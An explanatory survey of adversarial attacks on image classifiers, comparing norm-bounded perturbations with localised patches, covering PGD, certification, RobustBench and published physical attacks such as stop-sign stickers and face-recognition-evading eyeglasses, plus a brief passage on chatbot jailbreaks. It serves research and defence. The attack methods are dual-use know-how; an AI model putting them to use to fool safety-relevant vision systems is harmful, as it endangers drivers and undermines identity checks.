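# Norm-bounded and localised adversarial attacks: why research favoured the first, and which defences carry over to the second

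## The two attackers defined

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph, which changed the label it received from GoogLeNet, a well-known network of the time.

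An attacker can also try to fool a classifier by putting a sticker on the stop sign. A person can still read the sign, but the network may classify it as "speed limit". A norm-bounded attack, like the invisible pattern, may alter every pixel as long as the norm of the change, a measure of its overall size, stays under a budget. A localised attack may set pixels to any valid value, but only inside a small region. It usually takes the form of an adversarial patch, a contiguous block of optimised pixels that can often be printed. Researchers have studied norm-bounded attacks far more, and whether the resulting defences help against a patch depends on what each attacker may do.

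A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, since a claim of robustness can't be tested without one. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Norm-bounded and patch attackers can have the same aim and knowledge, but they differ in what they may change.

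### What each attacker may change

Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the network. The loss L(f(x), y) grows as the network's answer moves away from y. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) write the common form of the attack as finding the change δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Only the constraint is specific to the attacker, so changing it defines a different attacker without changing the rest of the problem.

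For a list v of n numbers, the L_p norm is

‖v‖_p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 the formula adds up the sizes of the changes. With p = 2 it gives ordinary distance, and as p goes to infinity it tends to the largest single change, the L_∞ norm. The size of a change depends on the scale of the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the range from 0 to 1, so turning one grey pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1. They also use L_0, which counts changed pixels and is not strictly a norm. They count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes.

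The norm-bounded attacker may choose any image in the set

{ x + δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1 },

with p equal to 1, 2 or ∞. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) includes the same condition on valid values, which authors often leave unstated.

For the patch attacker, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the set

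{ (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x'' : p in P, x'' any valid image }.

Here p is a mask, unrelated to the p of the norm. It is a grid with ones inside the block and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The picture keeps its original pixels where the mask is 0 and takes pixels from x'' where it is 1. P holds one mask for every position of the block, including positions on top of the object. The attacker's budget is the size of the block instead of ε, and Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender knows an upper limit on that size.

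Recent papers still use this definition. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) apply it in *PatchDEMUX* to classifiers that give one picture several labels, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also confines arbitrary changes to exactly one region. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses a looser version to attack CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It lets the optimiser learn the mask and penalises large masks, so the patch tends to be small but has no fixed size limit.

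The patch set also allows more than a physical attacker could do. A real sticker has to survive printing and changes of viewpoint, but Wu and colleagues ignore both when they simulate stickers on digital images. They point out that this makes their attacker somewhat stronger than someone using printed stickers, which is the safer error for a defender.

### Searching the allowed set

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker may move every value by ε, the output rises most when each value moves in the direction of its weight's sign. With n values and weights of average size m, the output then shifts by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift therefore grows with n, which is large for images. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same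 method to work. Their attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves each pixel value by ε, in a single step, in the direction that the gradient's sign indicates would raise the loss. With ε = 0.25, the attack gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update, up to notation, as

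x' ← Π( x' + α · sign(∇L(f(x'), y)) ).

The attacker starts from a random point in the allowed set and computes the gradient of the loss. The attacker then moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection Π, which returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. These steps repeat for some number of rounds, after which the attacker may start again from another random point and keep the best result.

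The two attackers use different projections. For an L_∞ budget, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and then to the valid range. For a patch at a fixed position, it restores every pixel outside the block and clips the values inside to between 0 and 1. Jacob and colleagues describe PGD over the patch set as a common way to make patches. The attacker must choose the position separately, because a gradient with respect to pixel values does not indicate where to move the block.

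PGD finds strong attacks but is not guaranteed to find the strongest. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their experiments used L_∞ sets, so the results don't show whether the same holds for a search over patch positions. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

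An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, and an attack made with that knowledge is called white-box. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may have to work from the model's answers to chosen inputs or from a substitute model. An adaptive attacker knows the weights and also designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider this the proper test of a defence, following the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, but may not keep the method secret.

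Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images. The defended network still had adversarial examples that the older attacks had failed to find.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and more than 64% under weaker black-box attacks.

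A defender wants to know a model's accuracy under the worst attack that the threat model allows. Carlini and colleagues note that computing this exactly is usually intractable. Accuracy under the attacks that have been tried is therefore only an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof exists that no attack in the threat model can change the answer.

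Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report that their model had 83.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57.6% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches. On the much larger ImageNet, with patches of 42 × 42 pixels, it reached 13.9% certified accuracy. The best uncertified defence of the time had fallen to 14% robust accuracy under a newly designed attack. The 13.9% is guaranteed against every patch of that size, while a stronger attack could lower the 14% further. However, the certified model's clean accuracy was about 44% instead of 71%, and a certificate gives no assurance about inputs outside its threat model.

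### One image under both budgets

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 values in total. In this example, the norm-bounded attacker has an L_∞ budget of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The patch attacker has a block of 32 × 32 pixels, which covers about 2% of the image and contains 3,072 values.

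| Largest possible change | L_∞ budget of 8/255 | 32 × 32 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L_0) | 50,176 | 1,024 |
| Largest single change (L_∞) | about 0.031 | 1 |
| Distance (L_2) | about 12.2 | about 55.4 |
| Sum of changes (L_1) | about 4,722 | 3,072 |

The formula gives L_2 distances of about 12.2 (8/255 × √150,528) and 55.4 (√3,072). All the entries are maximums. A value can change by a full 1 only if it starts at 0 or 1, so on a uniformly mid-grey image the patch reaches an L_∞ change of 0.5 and an L_2 change of about 27.7. The patched image is still far outside both the L_∞ set and an L_2 set of radius 12.2.

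Under L_1 the order reverses, and the patch is the smaller change. In the linear model above, the norm-bounded attacker can shift the output by 4,722 times the average weight, and the patch attacker can shift it by 3,072 times the average weight inside the block. The patch attacker chooses where to put the block, and can match the norm-bounded attacker if the weights in some block are about one and a half times as large as the overall average. Real networks are not linear, so this is only a rough guide to how the two attacks compare.

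A norm budget large enough to cover the full patch also allows strong changes to the whole image. The L_∞ budget would have to be 1, which allows every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all images the same label. An L_2 budget would have to be 55.4, which also allows a change of about 36/255 to every value in the image. An L_1 budget would have to be 3,072, which allows a change of about 5/255 everywhere.

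### The shape of the two sets

When the block's position is fixed, the patch set is a box in which 3,072 of the 150,528 values can range from 0 to 1 and the other 147,456 cannot change. The L_∞ set is also a box, but every value can vary only within a narrow range.

The difficulty comes from the choice of position. A 32 × 32 block fits into the image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 places, and the patch set is the union of the boxes for all these places. This union is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. For example, averaging two copies of an image, one with a patch in the top left corner and the other with a patch in the bottom right, gives a half-strength change in both corners, which no single block can cover.

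*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) explains that the methods for proving robustness that scale well bound a network's output over convex sets, and that L_p sets are convex whenever p is at least 1. For a patch, a verifier can check each position separately, which means solving 37,249 problems per image for one block and nearly 700 million for two.

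The alternative is to enclose the union in a convex set, which also admits some changes the attacker could not make. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let the attacker alter a few groups, each by a limited L_2 amount. Their best enclosing set limits the sum of the groups' L_2 changes. Compared with treating the choice of groups exactly, it loosened the computed bound by 0.34% on average and took less than 3% as long. Their model differs from the patch set above because a block that straddles a border between groups counts as several groups, and the pixels inside it can change only by a limited amount.

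### Patches and sparse attacks

In a sparse, or L_0-bounded, attack, the attacker may change a limited number of pixels, anywhere in the image, to any valid value. Levine and Feizi observe that an m × m patch is a sparse attack on m² pixels that must form a block, and Deng, He and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *FocusBranch*. A proof that covers every sparse attack on 1,024 pixels therefore also covers every 32 × 32 patch, but a proof against patches does not cover sparse attacks in general.

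The extra condition removes nearly all of the attacker's choices. Deng and colleagues count about 2.4 trillion ways to pick five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. A 5 × 5 block has five times as many pixels but only 576 possible positions in the same image. In the larger image, the number of ways to pick 1,024 pixels has more than 2,000 digits, while a block of that size has 37,249 possible positions.

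A sparse attack can also reach the whole picture. In a 224 × 224 image, changing 1,024 pixels is enough to alter one in every 7 × 7 square. If the same number of pixels formed a single block, the damage would be confined to one place and the other 98% of the picture would be untouched.

The two attackers are therefore better distinguished by whether the change is global or local than by whether a norm limits it. Norms can limit a patch too, for example to at most 1,024 changed pixels with no single change above 1. Wu and colleagues let the attacker place a rectangle anywhere and define an explicit L_∞ limit inside it, which they set to the full range of pixel values. Shuffling the pixels of δ into new positions leaves its L_0, L_1, L_2 and L_∞ sizes unchanged, so no budget in these measures can require the changes to lie side by side, and the mask p adds that requirement.

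## Why research concentrated on norm-bounded perturbations

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printed sticker that caused a classifier to label a photograph of a banana as a toaster with 99% confidence. In *Adversarial Patch*, they remarked that most earlier work on attack and defence had dealt with small or imperceptible changes. Three years later, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) still described research as largely focused on norm-bounded attacks. They found two published defences that fitted their patch threat model, and broke both. Xiang and colleagues listed three more that came with proofs in the same year, but still called defence against patches an open problem.

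All of these researchers were presenting work on patches, so they had a reason to stress how little of it there was. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give a count in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, although Gilmer had also worked on the sticker. They found well over fifty recent defence papers that shared what they called the standard rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and makes a norm-bounded attack on it. However, they had set out to survey defences against restricted changes, so their count shows how uniform that literature was but doesn't give its share of all research.

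### How far the gap has closed

Counts of papers by threat model would show how far research concentrated on norm-bounded perturbations, but the large bibliographies don't sort their entries that way. Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list, which uses a trained classifier to pick out relevant papers, had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026, grouped by month.

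RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, gives a narrower count. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, of which 166 compete under an L_∞ budget and 20 under an L_2 budget. It has no patch track, so patch defences could not be ranked there. These figures cover only ranked models, so they may not reflect what the field studies.

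Work on patches has grown. *MRCert* (2026), a method for certifying predictions on patched images, cites at least seven earlier papers on certified patch defence and a survey of the subject. Shared tests have developed more slowly. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) introduced a large dataset and a common evaluation for object detectors, but *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still described the benchmark data as limited and noted that several groups had built their own. Surveys have also lagged. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), which is devoted to patches, reports that most earlier surveys concentrate on imperceptible changes and cover patches thinly or with outdated material.

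### Where the preference came from

The best-documented explanation is historical. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change usually too small for a person to see could make a leading network mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. Gilmer and colleagues trace the later focus on small changes partly to this result, which had no security motive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then turned it into a measurable task, the error rate within a norm budget. They intended this as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. This account of their intention comes from the 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, which Goodfellow co-wrote, so it is close to first-hand.

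It is harder to establish why the result attracted so many people. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, guesses that it feels wrong for a model to make an obvious mistake when the scene has hardly changed for us. This is a reasonable guess, since a classifier's failure is less surprising when somebody has stuck a bright sticker on the picture.

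A small enough budget also ensures that the altered image keeps the original's label, so a program can mark the model's answer without anyone looking at the picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm ball as a way to propagate labels from known images to nearby ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the same reason for the community's choice. Replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers needed a rule that kept the cat in the picture, and they used the norm as a proxy for visual similarity.

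A patch is more likely than a norm-bounded perturbation to make the original label wrong, because a block of 32 × 32 pixels can cover a small object completely. Chiang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's answer differs from the original label, so they assume that the label is still correct after the patch is applied. This assumption is usually safe when the object is large and the block is small.

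Many papers instead argued that changes should be small because an attacker has to escape human notice. Gilmer and colleagues quote several that treat imperceptibility as part of the danger, for example by describing changes as "quasi-imperceptible to a human". This argument may have done more to justify the research than to start it, because the first work on small changes had nothing to do with security.

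Published papers partly support mathematical convenience as an explanation. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because its precise definition helps researchers build defences in a principled way. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticise the model, agree that the number of papers shows how much quantifiable rules encourage follow-up work. However, a patch of fixed size is also precisely defined, and when its position is fixed, the projection step is as easy as clipping to an L_∞ budget. Convenience therefore better explains why researchers wanted a fixed budget than why they chose a norm.

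Patches take more computation to certify against because a straightforward certificate has to cover every position the patch could occupy, and training for such certificates repeats that work at every step. Chiang and colleagues reduced the computation by training on a small sample of positions, and they found the full check tolerable at test time. The computation was therefore an obstacle, but one that could be overcome on small images. The idea that it pushed researchers towards norm-bounded perturbations is an inference, as is the similar suggestion about physical tests, which have to deal with changes in lighting, viewpoint, distance and camera resolution.

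Brown and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference in effort between digital and physical tests. On a computer, they measured success rates by pasting patches at random places into 400 images for each patch size. Their physical evidence was photographs and a video of a printed sticker, plus a trial on a phone app, where the patch worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. Anyone who wants a precise figure will prefer the digital test. But researchers can study patches entirely on a computer, and many do, so the effort of printing and photographing can't explain why they neglected digital patches too.

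### RobustBench and its fixed budgets

By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) proposed a common test in *RobustBench*. They fixed the budgets at 8/255 for L_∞ and 0.5 for L_2 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For ImageNet they set the L_∞ budget at 4/255. They ran the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model.

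AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change, measured by the norm, that produces a wrong label. The fourth is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, models that make random choices and models that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, because standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness.

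This arrangement makes results from different years comparable. In 2021 the leading model on the CIFAR-10 L_∞ track had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 collection has 75.28% under the same budget. To compare patch results in this way, researchers would have to agree on the size, shape and number of patches, and they have used different sizes. Chiang and colleagues tested the two older defences with patches covering about 2% or more of an ImageNet picture, while Xiang and colleagues used 3% when they studied why ordinary networks fail.

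RobustBench can't have caused the original imbalance. Croce and colleagues say they began with L_∞ and L_2 because these were already the most studied settings, and they left room for extensions. The leaderboard probably helped to maintain the preference, since researchers could get a recognised ranking for a new norm-bounded defence but not for a patch defence. This too is an inference about incentives, and nobody appears to have measured the effect.

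### Gilmer and colleagues' critique

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input may be a slightly changed photograph or something the attacker made from scratch. They sort attackers into five classes by what inputs the attackers may submit, and look for a real system that each class would threaten.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
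|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
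| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attack to succeed and will accept cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the match. The spammer doesn't start from a given message. These attackers already exist, and none of them needs to hide a change from a careful observer.

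The first row is the critique's main point. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling case. They grant that a less visible attack can be better for the attacker, who may be able to deny it or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from another image, so defenders can't assume the attacker will stop after the first attempt.

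They add that an L_p budget is a poor measure of visibility. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every L_p norm. Two altered pictures can also be the same L_2 distance from the original and look very different from each other, with one plainly damaged. Borji notes that a change with a small norm can remove an edge or a corner that people rely on, because the norm weights every pixel equally. So the standard rules do not match even the first class in the table, which they resemble most.

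#### The stop sign

Papers on small perturbations have often cited the danger that an altered stop sign poses to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction has no reason to keep the alteration small. That person could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it down. A fallen sign defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle, and knocking one down requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall by accident, so cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. A classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs might therefore not be an improvement.

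This argument also counts against patches. Gilmer and colleagues apply it to an experiment with stickers on stop signs, which they say took a lot of effort and expertise compared with putting a bag over the sign. They also apply it to an earlier study that used specially printed glasses to impersonate another person to a face recognition system. If a guard is watching, a good prosthetic mask would serve the attacker better because it could fool both the guard and the machine. A patch is most useful to an attacker who needs the object to stay in place and look roughly normal to passers-by, or who wants one particular wrong label, but causing a crash at a junction requires neither.

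Evidence from industry supports the same conclusion. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, observe that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* is more favourable to researchers. Its survey of 271 practitioners found that the threat models behind the six most studied kinds of attack all apply to some real uses of AI. But research often assumes that the attacker has information that is rarely available in practice. White-box patch attacks depend on that assumption as much as white-box norm-bounded attacks do.

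#### Attacks without a small change

Gilmer and colleagues propose a simple check on the standard rules called the test set attack, in which the attacker leaves the image unchanged and hopes the model misclassifies it. Every defence they surveyed misclassifies some unaltered images, so the attack sometimes works, and it works more often if the defence has lowered accuracy on such images.

Bunzel's figures suggest that this is still a concern. Adversarially trained models on RobustBench have clean accuracy 4 to 14 percentage points lower on average, depending on the track, than undefended networks with identical architectures, where the latter's accuracy is known. The objection also applies beyond norm-bounded defences, since Levine and Feizi's certified patch defence lost a great deal of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

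Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper prints his view separately. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A single gradient step finds an error for most images on an undefended network, while ordinary test errors are scattered and harder to exploit. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If that share is q, the expected accuracy is

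(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

In his example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure assumes a ten-step attack with an L_∞ budget. An operator who expected sticker attacks would have to use robust accuracy against patches in the formula, and might reach a different decision.

The critique also includes a small experiment on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits and that nobody had yet broken under its L_∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues changed the background pixels without limit but left the digit and a narrow margin around it alone. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although a person could still read every digit. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at random, needed a median of six tries to find an error.

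Neither result shows the defence failing against the attacks it was designed to resist. The changes are so large that a norm budget wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. Improving the defence under the standard rules could not be expected to stop them, which is why Gilmer and colleagues think defenders can learn so little from those rules about attackers who may make visible changes.

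### Who is checking the input

Brown and colleagues had already questioned the need for concealment. Many systems run without anyone inspecting every input, so an attacker may not care whether a change is visible. Someone who noticed a patch might not understand its purpose and could mistake it for art. Brown and colleagues also expected attackers to turn to larger changes once defenders had built models to resist small ones.

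Borji extends the argument to systems that process images in bulk. If a service verifies millions of faces, having a person check them defeats the purpose of automating it. Where someone watches only some of the time, the attacker can wait until nobody is looking. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* adds that remote cameras often have little human oversight, and that in public places a patch can pass for a logo or graffiti.

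These arguments are convincing against requiring every attack to be imperceptible, but they don't show that patches are common in practice, and they apply only where nobody reviews the decision later. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a number plate altered to fool a traffic camera. If the camera misreads the plate, a person may review the photograph, and a wrongly ticketed driver can challenge the fine in court. The attacker would therefore do better to make the plate unreadable for people too, with a spray or fake mud.

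Borji concludes that researchers should drop the bound. Let g(x) be the correct label according to experts and f(x) the model's answer. He would count an altered image x' as adversarial whenever

g(x') = g(x) and f(x') ≠ g(x).

This covers patches, rotations and blur as well as invisible noise. He would also measure accuracy over a range of changes, from none to severe, instead of at a single budget. However, someone has to supply the correct label, g(x'), for each altered image, which was unnecessary when the budget was small.

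Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no known function can decide whether a change has preserved an image's content. They suggest collecting several families of transformations that people agree are harmless, and keeping some out of training to use as a test. This would show whether a defence generalises, but it would not find the worst case, because an attacker who optimises against the model usually does more damage than a transformation chosen in advance.

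### The case for norm-bounded research

The most common reply is that norm-bounded robustness is a minimum standard. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model without it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers, though they accept that a model with it may also fail.

Whether this is true depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads image files can alter every pixel slightly, so a model that is secure against them must withstand norm-bounded attacks, among others. Someone with a sticker can't alter the rest of the scene. The patch set and the L_∞ set each contain images that the other lacks, so a classifier could in principle resist every sticker of a given size and still fail on a faint pattern over the whole picture. Norm-bounded robustness is therefore not logically necessary against stickers alone. The "almost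 certainly" of Carlini and colleagues is better read as a prediction that models fragile in one way will be fragile in others.

Other reasons for this research are scientific and do not depend on claims about real attackers. Carlini and colleagues give two. The first is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random conditions, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an optimiser that searches for failures may find it. The second is to compare machines with people. Networks can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs yet do no better than random guessing after changes that would not trouble a person, which suggests that networks and people reach their decisions differently.

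Croce and colleagues add that norm-bounded robustness has been useful outside security, for example in adapting a trained network to a new task, interpreting what networks have learned and improving generalisation. These uses do not require a realistic attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues do not object to them. They ask authors either to model a plausible threat or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes.

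They are more sceptical that solving the toy problem would solve others. By 2018 the best methods trained directly on the norm-bounded objective, and their gains did not seem to transfer to other threat models. Even on the norm-bounded problem, progress had been hard to measure. Three papers by Carlini and his co-authors had shown that weak attacks in the original tests made 18 proposed defences look stronger than they were. RobustBench later reduced this problem by standardising the attacks, but to do so it excluded the kinds of model that are hardest to test.

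The dispute was still largely unsettled two years after the critique. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a "standard" threat model, under which a network is robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test images, but finds it still unclear how this model applies to vision systems in use.

### The debate since 2025

The argument has since moved to large language models. Rando and colleagues, who include Carlini, call norm-bounded robustness a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and say many evaluations still lack rigour. But they look back on it with some approval because the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, success meant a wrong label, and gradients gave an automatic way to search for strong attacks.

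Work on chatbots has none of these advantages. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers have tried to prevent, such as instructions for building a bomb. The output is harmful whatever the prompt was, so there is no original input to stay close to and no natural perturbation budget. Researchers also have to decide whether an answer is really harmful, and they often leave that to another language model, which can be wrong or be attacked itself. Rando and colleagues found that, when they wrote their paper, people still devised better jailbreaks than automatic search did, which makes the worst case hard to estimate.

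Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that norm-bounded research was an artificial exercise and the field is finding its problems harder because it has at last taken on real ones. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a real system can be valuable even when nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow, formal problems, because a field that can't make progress on those has little hope with broader ones. They want each paper to state which of these two purposes it serves, and Gilmer and colleagues made a similar request in 2018.

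Their argument supports studying bounded problems in general, and a norm is only one way to set a bound. Patch attacks on image classifiers also fit the argument, because success means a wrong label, the size of the patch limits the attacker, and the attacker can use gradients to optimise the pixels inside it.

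## How localised attacks are made and why a small region is enough

Once the region is fixed, a patch attacker can optimise the pixels inside it with PGD. Doing this for one picture and one position produces an image-specific patch. A universal patch must also work in pictures the attacker has never seen, often at positions and angles the attacker can't choose.

Image-specific patches can be small, but they are fragile. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised a square of 42 × 42 pixels near the corner of a 299 × 299 picture, covering about 2% of the image and none of the main object. When they moved a finished square by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The square also failed in other pictures unless they copied a border of the original picture along with it.

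### Averaging over scenes

To make a patch that doesn't depend on its surroundings, Brown and colleagues optimised its average effect over many scenes. In slightly changed notation, they looked for the patch z that maximises

E[ log P(ŷ | A(z, x, l, t)) ].

Here A(z, x, l, t) is the picture x with the patch z scaled and rotated by t and pasted at location l, ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over random choices of picture, location and transformation. A pattern that relies on one background scores badly on this average, so the search tends to find patterns that work almost anywhere. Anish Athalye and colleagues had already used this method, known as expectation over transformation, to make 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many angles.

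The same idea extends to unknown networks. Brown and colleagues optimised one patch against four networks, then tested it on a fifth that they had not used in the optimisation. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. It was much less effective than the optimised patches, so showing the network a toaster does not fully explain the patches' effect.

A universal patch has to be larger than a change tailored to one image. Brown and colleagues contrast their results with a sparse attack that was tailored to each image and could fool a network on most of them by changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 picture, or 0.1%. Karmon and colleagues report that Brown's patch had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of white-box tests, and about 35% of the image when the patch was disguised.

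A physical attacker also has to allow for errors introduced by the printer and the camera. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) first attacked face recognition digitally, with faint changes to the whole face. These attacks succeeded every time and changed each pixel by 1.7 on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 on the same scale, which would have swamped such faint changes. Strong changes to a small area survive printing and scanning much better, so Sharif and colleagues put their changes on glasses instead.

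### Success rates of the early attacks

Sharif and colleagues designed patterned eyeglass frames, optimising each pattern over a set of photographs of its wearer, so the attack falls between image-specific and universal. The frames cost about 22 cents a pair to print and covered about 6% of the image. Three of the researchers wore them at a fixed distance from a camera, in a room without outside windows. Two of the three avoided recognition in at least 97% of photographs, on networks trained to recognise 10 and 143 people.

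The third wearer fooled the larger network every time but at first could not fool the smaller one. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, which may have made it likely to identify any face with glasses as him. His success rate against the smaller network rose to 80% with bigger frames that covered 10% of the image. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% across six pairings of wearer and target. In the two weakest pairings, the success rate fell to zero once the system required a minimum confidence.

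In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to pass for graffiti. They wanted two sign classifiers, which they had built themselves, to label it a speed-limit sign. They photographed the sign from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour.

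These tests left out one part of a working car's task, finding the sign. Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped partly at random instead, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other.

LaVAN's best-known figures need a qualification too. Karmon and colleagues got these image-specific results by letting pixel values go beyond the range an image file can hold, which the localised threat model doesn't allow. Their universal patches used valid values, so those results are a fairer guide to what a patch covering 2% of the image can do.

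| Attack | Region | What one pattern covers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames (Sharif and colleagues) | 6% of the image, 10% in one case | Many photographs of one wearer | 80–100% for avoiding recognition, 16–100% for impersonation |
| Stop-sign stickers (Eykholt and colleagues) | Part of the sign's face | One sign at many distances and angles | 67–100% of still images, 85–88% of video frames |
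| Universal patch (Brown and colleagues) | About 10% of the image | Any scene | About 90% in digital white-box tests |
| LaVAN, image-specific (Karmon and colleagues) | 2% of the image | One picture and position | 79% for the chosen label at 90% confidence, with out-of-range values |
| LaVAN, universal (Karmon and colleagues) | 2% of the image | Unseen pictures | 74% for the chosen label, 79% for any wrong label |

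The rates are not directly comparable, because the tests used different networks, targets and success criteria. The choice of target alone makes a large difference. In LaVAN, universal patches aimed at "baseball" worked on almost every kind of picture, while those aimed at "volcano" mostly failed. Karmon and colleagues suggest that this is because a baseball has a distinctive local texture, whereas a volcano is recognisable by its overall shape, which is hard to convey in a small square.

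### What a patch does inside ResNet-50
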